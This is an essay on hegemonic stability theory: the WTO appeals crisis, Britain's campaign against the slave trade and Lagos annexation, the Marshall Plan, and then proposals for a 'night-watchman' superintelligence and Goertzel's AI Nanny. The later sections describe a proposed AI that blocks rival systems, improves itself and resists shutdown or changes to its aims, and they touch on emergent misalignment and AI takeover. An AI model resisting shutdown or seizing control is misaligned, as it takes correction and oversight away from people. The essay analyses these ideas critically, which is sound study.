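The WTO is a harder test than the IEA because the United States has stopped cooperating there. A government that loses a case before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven judges. Members appoint them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The Obama administration opposed a judge's reappointment in 2016, the first Trump administration blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

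On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the judges invented obligations nobody had agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Whether or not that complaint is justified, the case exposes a gap in Keohane's argument, because the court took few resources to maintain but maintaining it required every member's consent.

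The right to appeal still exists, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling never takes legal effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Lester points out that it returns the system to the later years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, when a losing party could also block a ruling. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the United States did this after a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act that favoured American-made parts. Other countries can do the same. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the European Union complains that Indonesia appealed into the void in a dispute over raw materials after declining repeated offers of arbitration.

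#### The substitute

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. It took effect on 30 April, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020). The founders relied on existing WTO rules that let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration, and they copied most of the WTO's appeals procedure. According to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten have 90 days to rule, and both governments promise in advance to accept the result.

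Starshinova (2023), in *Is the MPIA a Solution to the WTO Appellate Body Crisis*, asked whether the MPIA was a practical way to settle disputes or only a political declaration. Membership has since grown. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the total to 62 of the WTO's 166 members (counting the European Union and its 27 member states separately), and those 62 account for 60.4 per cent of world trade. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye remain outside.

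The trade figure overstates the MPIA's reach, since both sides in a dispute have to be members. If members traded with outsiders as readily as with one another, only about 36 per cent of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would be between two members.

The caseload is small. WTO Plurilaterals records two awards in more than six years, whereas the Appellate Body usually decided several appeals a year. In the first, the arbitrators largely upheld the European Union's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In the second, the European Union appealed a panel ruling on China's treatment of intellectual property, and the arbitrators reversed parts of it. The European Union and Türkiye also used arbitration for an appeal over medicines, although Türkiye is not a member. The dispute over European duties on Chinese electric cars may be a larger test. Under the WTO's *Agreed Procedures for Arbitration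 under Article 25 of the DSU* (2025), China and the European Union will take any appeal in that case to arbitration. The case was still before the panel in July 2026, when Australia made the submission summarized in DFAT's *Australia's Executive Summary* (2026).

A low caseload doesn't necessarily mean failure, because a government that can no longer escape a ruling by appealing has less reason to appeal. Costa Rica, for example, accepted a panel's ruling for Mexico in a dispute over avocados. WTO Plurilaterals summarizes a study by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, which found that MPIA members have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another, though governments already on good terms may also be the most likely to join. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as authoritative, although it has no judges left to overrule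 the panels.

The members are a k-group in Schelling's terms, and a fairly comfortable one, because they can withhold the benefit of binding appeals from countries that do not join. China, Japan and the European Union all belong and accept the same arbitrators despite their rivalry, which suggests that Grieco's objection has less force for a court than for chips.

#### What the substitute cannot do

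The MPIA cannot bind the United States, whose withdrawal made it necessary. In November 2026 Brazil, which is a member, asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, which under WTO rules only delays the panel. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The European Union in 2021 and Brazil soon afterwards passed laws allowing them to retaliate when an opponent does this. These laws restore some punishment, but they leave the injured country to decide how much is fair, and few countries are large enough for their retaliation to put much pressure on the United States.

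No one has found a way to restart worldwide trade negotiations. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) reports that Norway's ambassador, asked whether members were optimistic, replied "If I'm honest, not really". Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without decisions on reform, and that a long-standing ban on duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed. American withdrawal is only part of the reason, since the previous big round of talks, begun in 2001, broke down in 2008 while the United States was still taking part.

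In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every member. They also conclude that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals. Members may therefore have to choose between a stronger court without the United States and a weaker one that it might accept.

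### Which functions survive

Other American withdrawals show a similar division. In January 2017 the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it had largely designed. The eleven remaining countries suspended some provisions that mainly Washington had wanted, signed the rest in March 2018, and later admitted Britain. When the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organization lost its largest donor. It kept working but cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

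| Function | After the hegemon withdrew or refused |
|---|---|
| Judging trade disputes between willing states | Survives in the MPIA, with few appeals so far |
| Holding the strongest state to trade rulings | Lost, because it can appeal into the void |
| Writing trade rules | Survives in smaller groups, stalled worldwide |
| Paying for joint health programmes | Survives on a smaller budget |
| Lending in an international panic | Failed in 1931, when no country took it on |

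The functions that survive best are cheap, and the members can perform them without the country that left. Judging disputes is the clearest example, since a few arbitrators cost almost nothing compared with a navy. The functions that suffer need either one very large contributor or power over the strongest state.

Crisis lending and security guarantees have not had a comparable modern test, because the United States still supplies both. One attempt at insurance began after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of South-East Asia agreed to lend one another reserves in an emergency. The arrangement grew into a $240 billion pool. But when South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to the Federal Reserve instead, and by 2025 no country had drawn on the pool.

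## Can a dominant power supply one function and leave the others alone?

When functions appear as items on a list, they look like separate jobs. Anyone who proposes an AI that would only keep the peace assumes that they really are separate. But one function can depend on another in at least three ways, and all of them could happen on the lane:

- One function may pay for another. The farm buys gravel with the money it earns from milk, so it can't go on filling potholes if the dairy fails.
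- One function may be a means of performing another. Nobody can clear snow from a lane full of parked cars, so whoever drives the plough also needs some control over parking. Parking is then a **supporting function**, a task that is not one of the agency's ends but that it must perform to achieve them.
- The failure of one function may destroy another. If nobody clears the drains, the next flood washes out the gravel.

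Supporting functions are the most likely to make an agency grow, because its original task depends on them and it would fail at that task if it refused them. Money and drainage also matter, but someone else could manage them.

### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a good test because it had a single stated purpose. In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from the trade, although British ships had recently carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) covers the next sixty years. Foreign slavers took over the business, although abolitionists had expected other countries to copy Britain.

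During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy could seize enemy slave ships under the laws of war. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in the case of a French ship, the *Louis*, that the navy had no such right in peacetime. He said Britain could not free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe". Britain therefore needed each government's permission to search that country's ships. It sought this permission through treaties and paid for some of them. Spain received £400,000 for one in 1817.

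The treaties also set up *mixed courts*, in which a British judge and a judge from the other country decided whether a captured ship was a slaver. These courts condemned more than 600 ships and freed nearly 80,000 people. But the courts enforced only the law that governments had made by treaty, as the legal historian Lobban points out, so slavers switched to the flags of countries that had not signed. Many chose the American flag, because the United States refused to allow searches until 1862.

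Patrols also had to catch a large share of the ships to make the trade unprofitable. Suppose a voyage costs 100 and brings in 130 if the ship gets through. If the navy catches one ship in ten, the average income is 117 and the trade is still profitable. The navy would have to catch 23 per cent of the ships to wipe out the profit, or half of them if a successful voyage brought in 200. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about 10 per cent of the traffic.

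Britain responded by increasing its ships off West Africa from fewer than ten before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. At their peak, anti-slavery patrols used over 14 per cent of the navy's fleet, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). In 1839 Parliament also authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. The next year Captain Joseph Denman destroyed slave-trading stations on the African coast at Gallinas. The government's lawyers later decided such raids were illegal, and a slave trader sued Denman in a case that took six years.

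Brazil had banned the slave trade in 1831 but did not enforce the ban. In 1845 the British Parliament let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and try them in British courts, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil passed a new law against the trade that September, and the trade had almost ended by 1853.

*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes the popular story that gunboats did this alone. In the 1830s the Brazilian government was too weak to enforce a ban against its own planters and merchants. By 1850 it was stronger, and it did not want to quarrel with Britain when it expected a conflict with Argentina. Britain could frighten the Brazilian government into acting, but it could not have policed Brazil's coast and plantations for decades afterwards.

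### From patrols to a colony

The campaign went furthest on land at Lagos, a small island kingdom in what is now Nigeria. British officials believed that African rulers would more readily stop selling people if they could sell something else, so they encouraged the export of palm oil. In 1851 the navy attacked Lagos, then a major slave port, and replaced its king, Kosoko, with his uncle Akitoye, who agreed to end the trade.

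Smith's *The Lagos Consulate 1851-1861* (1978) describes how each British intervention led to another. The new king was weak and Kosoko was still nearby with an army, so a British consul stayed to protect the settlement. By 1861 an official in London noted that the consul had been ruling Lagos for years. That spring the consul, Henry Foote, twice attacked the neighbouring town of Porto Novo, whose king was keeping palm oil from reaching Lagos. Foote estimated that the second attack killed about 500 defenders. One man on his own side died. Britain was now using force to protect the palm oil trade, the substitute for the slave trade, as well as to suppress the slave trade itself.

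In June 1861 the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, ordered the annexation of Lagos, calling it "indispensable to the complete suppression of the Slave Trade" in the region. *Treaty with Lagos, 1861* gives the same purpose, along with protecting the inhabitants and preventing wars to capture slaves. King Dosunmu signed it in August, after what he described as a threat to open fire on the town.

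The acting consul then reported to London that Lagos had no police or jails, and that a colony there would need a garrison of about 200 men, new steamers and a tax on imports. An official at the Colonial Office, which had to run the colony, later called it "a deadly gift from the Foreign Office". By the 1890s British rule had spread from Lagos over most of the Yoruba country inland.

### Did the purpose require the expansion?

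The historians Ajayi and Austen, whom Smith quotes, called abolition "a mere pretext for seeking economic and political domination". Smith thinks this is as oversimplified as taking the official reasons at face value. Slavers were still shipping people from elsewhere on that coast in 1861, and French agents were recruiting contract labourers in ways that were not much better. The Colonial Office also did not want Lagos, which is hard to reconcile with a general plan to acquire colonies. But Smith accepts that French activity triggered the decision. In March 1861 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote that if Britain did not act, "the French will be beforehand with us".

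*Property Rights and Empire Building* (Hopkins, 1980) puts more weight on economics and treats changes in property rights as both a cause and a consequence of the annexation. This is plausible because merchants who lend money and buy land want courts that uphold their claims.

A comparison in Smith's book weakens the official case. In the Niger Delta, further east on the same coast, Britain had the same aim but ruled only informally until 1885. Smith explains that it was easier to keep order for trade there and that the French were not competing for control. So suppressing the slave trade does not seem to have required a colony. Suppression explains why Britain had a consul and gunboats at Lagos, but palm oil and French competition better explain why it annexed the town. The antislavery and commercial motives are hard to separate because selling palm oil was both a means of ending the slave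 trade and good business for British merchants.

### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 5,000 British lives, mainly through disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Ships, diplomacy and courts made up only 0.05 percentage points of that. The largest losses were the slave-trading business itself, at 0.55, and exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. (The items in their table add up to 1.95. The published total appears to leave out 0.17 for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps to avoid counting them twice.)

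A budget for enforcement alone would therefore have covered less than 3 per cent of the cost. Much of the rest came from giving up slavery within the empire while competitors kept it, so Britain would have lost that money even without naval patrols. Enforcement was also cheap because Britain already had the world's largest navy, which taxpayers supported for other reasons, while a country with no other use for a navy would have had to build one.

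The campaign also conflicted with free trade. Sugar from Cuba and Brazil was cheaper because enslaved people grew it. British duties kept most of it out and cost British consumers more than £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. In 1841 a government that tried to equalize the duties fell, partly because of abolitionist opposition. When Parliament equalized them in 1846, British demand for slave-grown sugar rose, which helped fund the slave trade that the navy was trying to stop. Slavers were soon taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

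Britain kept up its patrols against the slave trade partly because of the voters who cared most about abolition. After 1832, Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the abolitionist movement, made up about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Gwee and Tan find that moral conviction best explains how members of Parliament voted on keeping the patrols. Even so, an 1850 motion to end them won 154 votes, with 232 against.

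### The Marshall Plan as a security measure

In February 1947, Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece and Turkey, and the United States took over both commitments. Elsewhere in Europe, American officials feared that hunger and unemployment would bring communist parties to power in France and Italy, where these parties had won about 28 and 19 per cent of the vote in 1946. They worried less about a Soviet invasion, which they did not expect soon.

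An army does little against that danger. In May 1947 George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, advised that American aid should aim to restore Europe's economy rather than to fight communism as such. Economic recovery was meant to support security, and the aid cost the United States roughly 1 per cent of its national income a year.

Recovery soon required more security in turn. Western Europe needed German coal and steel, but a German revival frightened the French, who wanted an American promise of protection before they would accept it. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 gave them one. *A Really Big Question* quotes Gilpin's later remark that "every economic system rests on a particular political order". The planners of the late 1940s had found that the political order also depended on the economic system. After the Korean War began, Congress folded the Marshall Plan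 into a programme that gave priority to military aid.

The planners may have been wrong about the danger. The historian Alan Milward argued that Western Europe was already recovering in 1947 and was short of dollars mainly because it was investing so much. The French and Italian communists had also left their governments that May, before any Marshall aid arrived. Prosperity did little to reduce their support. The French party still won about 26 per cent of the vote in 1951, and the Italian party's share rose to nearly 23 per cent in 1953. The aid probably made moderate governments' work easier, but it's hard to show that Western Europe would have turned communist without it.

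### Did the Depression cause the war?

The planners had the 1930s in mind. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when about a third of German workers were unemployed. The price of raw silk, which Japan sold mostly to Americans, fell by more than half, and the resulting hardship in the countryside helped army officers who wanted to conquer Manchuria. Britain and France cut their budgets and were slow to rearm.

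The best evidence that the economic failure itself mattered comes from comparing German towns. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), found that the Nazi vote rose more in places with closer ties to the Danat-Bank, which failed in the crisis of 1931. These towns shared the national politics and resentment of the peace treaty found in the rest of Germany, so the bank's failure probably explains part of the difference. A lender that had kept German banks open might therefore have slowed the Nazis' rise.

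But the Depression was not enough to produce dictatorship or war. American output fell about as far as Germany's, yet the United States elected Franklin Roosevelt and remained a democracy. Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922 and Japanese officers had murdered Manchuria's ruler in 1928, both before the Depression began. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, when the Nazi vote was falling, because conservative politicians thought they could control him. Germany had gone from mass unemployment to a shortage of workers by the time he attacked Poland in 1939. Economic collapse helped bring people who wanted war to power, but what they did afterwards depended much more on their aims and on whether other countries resisted them.

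### Protecting people from open markets

The designers of the postwar economy also wanted to avoid the opposite mistake, which was to keep markets open or currencies stable however much people at home suffered. Ruggie, in *International regimes, transactions, and change* (1982), called their compromise **embedded liberalism**. Governments would open their markets to one another, but each could still protect its own people from unemployment and sudden losses. The trade rules let a country restrict imports temporarily when those imports seriously harmed one of its industries, and the monetary rules let it control capital flows.

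Ruggie used this to criticize hegemonic stability theory. He argued that a hegemon's power can explain why an order exists but not what it is for. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 were both dominant, yet they supported quite different economic systems, and a victorious Nazi Germany would have built yet another kind.

Ruggie's argument also suggests how a dominant power can leave a supporting function to others. Open markets keep their support only if somebody helps the people they hurt, but the United States could rely on national governments, such as France's, to do this as long as it accepted rules that let them. The economist Dani Rodrik later found that countries more exposed to trade tend to have larger governments. This fits Ruggie's account but doesn't show that the spending kept voters in favour of trade.

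The arrangement's weak point is that each government may neglect its share of the work. The United States created a programme in 1962 to retrain and support workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it was always small compared with the losses, and it stopped accepting new applications in July 2022. As hegemon, the country could rely on other governments to compensate their workers, but it did rather little for its own, some of whom then voted against the system.

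### Functions that stayed narrow

Many international bodies have done a single job for decades without acquiring an army or a colony. In 1865 twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union. Before that, clerks at many borders wrote out each telegram and handed it to a colleague on the other side to send on. The union agreed on common equipment, codes and charges. A century later the International Organization for Standardization set standard dimensions for shipping containers, so that a crane in Rotterdam could lift one from Yokohama.

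Nobody needs a navy to enforce such rules. A shipping company that builds boxes of an odd size mostly hurts itself, because other companies' ships and cranes can't handle them. But a ban on slave trading becomes more profitable to break as more slavers obey it, because slaves become scarcer.

Standards create losers, since somebody has to replace old equipment. The American company Sea-Land had thousands of 35-foot containers when the international standard became 20 and 40 feet. But such losses happen once, and companies can bear them. It is harder for a technical body to stay out of politics when its rules keep moving money between countries. The United States nearly left the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, in 2019 because the union's rates made it cheap to post small parcels from China to America. The members settled the dispute by letting the United States set its own rates.

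Other governments may also use a narrow body for their own purposes. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages. Nearly every bank relies on it, so exclusion is a severe punishment. The European Union ordered it to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022. SWIFT had not sought this role, but it had become useful enough that governments wanted to control it.

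The campaign against smallpox is more like the one against the slave trade, because it also depended on the least cooperative places. The World Health Organization began an intensified programme in 1967, with vaccine from the Soviet Union and the United States. The programme cost about $300 million over some twelve years. No government or business profited from keeping the disease, and national health workers did most of the vaccinating, so the organization didn't have to take over any country's health service. Vaccinators in India and Bangladesh sometimes used force on people who refused. But routine vaccination was no longer needed after the last natural case, which occurred in Somalia in 1977.

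## Do the functions of a minimal singleton resemble those of a hegemon?

A ban on war needs an enforcer, unlike a standard for shipping containers, and the fullest proposal for a minimal singleton starts from such a ban. Eric Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, published it in 2025 on the forum LessWrong as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He proposes that a leading country or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, and limit its job to keeping the peace.

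He imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that the decisive advance will take only a year or two, and that researchers have learned how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. Even then, a small group could use AI to make a biological weapon, or a country that was losing the race might start a nuclear war before its rival won. A night-watchman AI could be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

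### Nozick's minimal state

The name comes from the *night-watchman state*, an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps the monopoly on force it needs to do so, and does almost nothing else. Neyman applies the idea at the level of states. His AI would stop invasions and genocides but leave ordinary murders to national police.

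Nozick's argument helps distinguish a hegemon from a singleton. He imagined people without a government hiring agencies to protect them, until one agency came to dominate an area. That agency isn't yet a minimal state, because it protects only its clients and outsiders still enforce their own rights. It becomes one when it forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable, and compensates the outsiders by protecting them too.

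The United States resembles the dominant agency in that it protects selected allies, while other countries keep their own armies. The night-watchman AI would take both further steps. It would forbid countries to settle disputes by invasion, and it would protect all of them, including those that never signed the treaty.

### What the night watchman would do

The singleton's main duty is to stop invasions, genocides and mass-casualty attacks. Neyman expects a warning would usually be enough. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the AI would tell the Russian government that it could not succeed. If the army marched anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Such warnings rely on prestige, or a reputation for power. But Gilpin's dominant powers earned their prestige by winning a great war, and a new AI would have no record, so some government would probably test it.

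To stop attacks, the AI has to detect them in advance. An army gathering at a border is easy to spot, but a bioterrorist may need only a laboratory. Suppose a million people have the skills to make a dangerous virus and one of them intends to. A system that flags one innocent person in a thousand would produce about a thousand innocent suspects, and somebody would have to decide what to do about them.

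Neyman wants the surveillance to be minimally intrusive. One commenter on his post suggested using AI inspectors. Unlike with human inspectors, the operator could wipe their memories after each search, so that only a report on banned weapons would leave the building. Another commenter replied that people would distrust such a promise by default, and that once the searches existed, it would be tempting to use them for other things.

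Another superintelligence would be the biggest threat to the night-watchman AI's position, so the AI would block the training of comparably powerful systems or audit them first. Because other countries would still want better AI, it would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more capable systems. It might fund this by doing business in the world economy. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed at its creation.

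Neyman adds some duties that have less to do with keeping the peace. The AI would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. He imagines England in 1700 trading its share of Canada to the other powers for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. He thinks such a treaty would have no legitimacy today, because the governments of 1700 did not speak for later generations or understand what they were trading. The AI would also prevent other kinds of *lock-in* (arrangements that later generations could not undo), such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. It would stop governments from using extortion in negotiations, too.

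| Duty | End or supporting function? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions, genocides and mass-casualty attacks | End | This is what keeping the peace means |
| Watch for threats | Supporting | The AI can't stop an attack it doesn't see |
| Block or audit rival superintelligences | Mostly supporting | A rival could overpower it, and a hostile one would also be a catastrophe in itself |
| Protect its own integrity | Supporting | Whoever rewrote its aims could end the peace |
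| Improve itself and earn money for this | Supporting | Other countries' AI can advance safely only if it advances too |
| Block early claims to space | Mostly an end | It protects future people's share, though a distant colony could also build a rival |
| Prevent lock-in | End | It keeps later generations' choices open |
| Stop extortion | End | It keeps negotiations fair |

Only the first duty is peacekeeping in the ordinary sense. The last three come from a wider aim that Neyman calls existential security, which includes not forfeiting the value of the long-term future. One commenter found the ban on underhanded negotiation too vague, and doubted that most countries would accept it or that major powers would give up invasion as a last resort. The same commenter considered the duty about space unnecessary. Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between them in the 1494 Treaty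 of Tordesillas, and the other powers mostly ignored it.

Bostrom has a better argument for that duty. Without a singleton, he writes, competing colonists might use up the resources of space in a race to claim them. He adds that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of the Earth. An agency that has to remain supreme therefore has its own reason to control who leaves Earth.

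Even without the last three duties, the supporting functions would be large. The AI would have to monitor biological laboratories and powerful AI projects in every country. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, the AI will have to watch more computers over time, although its purpose stays the same.

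### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made a less minimal proposal fourteen years earlier in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His proposed AI would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technology until they had worked out how to create much more intelligent machines safely. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

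| | Neyman's night watchman | Goertzel's nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Peace, and keeping the future open | Protection from technology, and an end to disease, involuntary death and scarcity |
| Surveillance | Minimally intrusive | Worldwide, online and physical |
| Rival technology | Blocks or audits it | Blocks whatever threatens its work |
| Changes to its goals | By agreed procedures only | Strongly inhibited, but it listens to people who think it has misread them |
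| Retirement | When the major powers agree | Within 200 years |

The two designs have nearly the same supporting functions, though their ends are quite different. Bostrom's definition would lead one to expect this, since any singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton with a narrower mandate would not provide houses and medicines, but it would still carry out surveillance and ban rivals.

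Goertzel's nanny would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This rule, which Neyman's proposal lacks, would give the public some protection against the AI, but it could also stop the AI from defending an unpopular minority.

Goertzel argued that a nanny would be much easier to build safely than an AI that keeps improving itself. According to the summary in *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed because they thought making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Neyman avoids this dispute by assuming that researchers have already solved those problems. The solutions also matter more for his AI, which improves itself, than for Goertzel's, which mostly would not.

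### Four functions side by side

| Function | In Neyman's proposal? | Weakest-link good? | Could a small group of states supply it? | Discretion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | Yes, as the main duty | Yes for preventing engineered pandemics, no for deterring invasions | Deterrence yes, worldwide prevention no | High when facts or borders are in dispute |
| **Rule enforcement** | Only for the AI's own rules | Yes for the ban on rival superintelligences, mostly no for trade rules | Yes among willing members, no against the strongest state | High |
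| **Open markets** | No | No, because one closed market leaves the others open | Yes | Moderate, mostly over exceptions |
| **Crisis lending** | No | No, it is closer to best-shot | Yes, if the group can create the currency that borrowers need | High, because somebody has to judge who is sound |

The proposed night watchman would perform none of Kindleberger's five functions. It would perform the security functions that Mandelbaum and Carney credited to American military power, and leave lending, tariffs and exchange rates to others. It therefore resembles a hegemon in its security functions, whereas hegemonic stability theory began with the economic ones.

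The table also contains an argument for Neyman's choice of duties. Groups of states have kept markets open and judged trade disputes without the United States, but they have no good way to deal with a single holdout. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If 36 of those countries supervised their projects strictly, the last one could still build the system that everybody feared. A hegemon has the same difficulty, as it had with North Korea. A singleton could act inside every country, so it would add most where a weakest-link good depends on the least cooperative government. (Deterring invasions is a partial exception, since alliances already do it fairly well.)

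However, the proposal still includes functions that need judgement. Telling a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory may be as hard as telling a sound bank from an insolvent one. Neyman accepts that some cases will be unclear and suggests leaving them to a panel of humans, AIs or both, much as courts interpret statutes. Alternatively, the AI could work out what such a panel would have decided, or what bargain the major powers would reach in proportion to their power.

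Under that last option, the AI would come close to fitting Gilpin's view that international rules mainly reflect what the strongest states want.

### A better world policeman?

One commenter wrote that the proposal is close in spirit to the United States acting as "world policeman" while promising to respect the sovereignty of countries that don't endanger others. The commenter suggested three ways an AI might do better, but was unsure about all of them.

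The AI might be able to make more credible commitments than governments can. The commenter doubted that this would matter much, because governments could already bind themselves, for example by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a rule, and don't do so because they don't know what they want to commit to. The commenter seems to have dismissed the difference too quickly. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe when carrying it out would expose the country that made it to the same fate. De Gaulle, for example, doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Paris. An AI that could disarm an invader at little risk to anyone would not have that problem.

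The AI might also be an impartial judge that nobody could sway, in which case the rules could be less precise. The commenter objected that impartial human judges are already available and that powerful states have rarely deferred to them. The American treatment of the WTO's appeals body supports this. But refusing to defer matters much less if the judge can enforce its rulings, so the more serious doubt is whether the AI would be impartial. Another commenter pointed to *emergent misalignment*, the finding that training an AI to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. If narrow training shapes an AI's broader character in this way, an AI trained as a watchman would probably acquire other values too, and governments would doubt its neutrality.

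The third advantage is that the AI might use its surveillance only for the agreed purpose. The commenter thought this could be "a big deal", and there is evidence that states find such restraint difficult. In January 1999 American officials said that American spies had worked under cover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Iraq had already accused the inspectors of spying, and the admission made it harder for later inspectors to persuade a suspicious government to let them in.

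The commenter's picture of the United States also leaves out how much a policeman's own interests affect its work. A hegemon overlooks an ally's offence if punishing it would mean losing a naval base. The night watchman would have no bases to lose, but building it would require its founders' agreement, and they could write exemptions for themselves into its rules.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the obvious candidate for an exemption. It has its own government, army and elections, but China claims it as a province and only about a dozen states recognize it as a country. A rule against invading other countries does not determine whether Taiwan counts as one, so it is unclear whether the rule would prohibit a Chinese landing there.

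Neyman would prefer the AI to prevent one, but thinks an explicit exception may be necessary to get China to sign. He is optimistic about such compromises because the American states agreed on their constitution despite disputes over representation and the slave trade. The slave trade compromise is an uncomfortable precedent, because it barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The people it harmed had no seat at the convention, and Taiwan might likewise have no seat in negotiations over the AI.

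A treaty exception that let China use force against Taiwan could leave Taiwan worse off than it is today. China now has to consider that the United States might fight. If the treaty still forbade attacks on China, the AI might have to stop the United States from defending Taiwan. The drafters could exempt both sides, but then the AI would have to allow a war between great powers, the kind of war it was most needed to prevent.

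A rule that protected every self-governing territory would be clearer, but China would probably refuse it. Both governments might accept a freeze of the current situation, but the AI would have to decide whether the freeze prohibited a blockade, a declaration of independence, or, in one commenter's example, Chinese police officers arriving in Taiwan to make arrests.

The United States has stayed vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, which discourages China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence. An AI's instructions are harder to keep vague when both the United States and China insist on inspecting them. The two powers would have to either decide in advance whether the AI should defend Taiwan or leave that to its judgement. A bargain that reflected relative power would not favour Taiwan's 23 million people against China's 1.4 billion.

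The stakes are also higher in Taiwan than in most disputed territories. As Rendall and colleagues note, Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. An exception for China could give one of the treaty's two main parties control of the chip factories that both need for AI.

### Does the theory apply to a singleton at all?

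Hegemonic stability theory explains how order can exist under anarchy, but a singleton ends anarchy. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch". Most of the theory's mechanisms would then no longer apply. Free riding is a problem for a hegemon because it can't tax other states, but Bostrom's singleton can. A hegemon pays for public goods when its own benefit exceeds the cost, while the night watchman would supply peace because its builders trained it to, whether or not it benefited.

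On this view, the right comparison is with a state. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* makes this comparison for an AI that only wants to enrich itself, and its abstract describes two situations. If people can move between AIs' territories, competition limits how much each AI can take. If a single AI has a monopoly, people can't escape, but the AI has an interest in keeping them productive and behaves like a rational autocrat.

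Suppose people produce 100 a year. An AI that seizes everything and ruins them gets 100 once. If it takes 40 every year, that income is worth 800 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. A hegemon has competitors, as the United States found when Russia bid for Kyrgyzstan's loyalty, while a singleton has a monopoly. This result is reassuring only if the AI needs what people produce, and a superintelligence with its own robots might not.

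If the night watchman is a servant, as intended, its closest existing counterparts are institutions to which governments delegate a limited task, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tested a superintelligent authority with a bounded mandate against six requirements (legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience) and found that it failed four.

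Rost thinks better institutional design might fix the failures of scope and resilience. The other two failures are more basic: citizens could not follow the AI's reasons, and they would remain at its mercy even if it never mistreated them. Central banks avoid the worst of these problems because a legislature can understand roughly what they do and change their mandate. But if the night watchman said that a laboratory was making a weapon, a parliament might not be able to check the claim.

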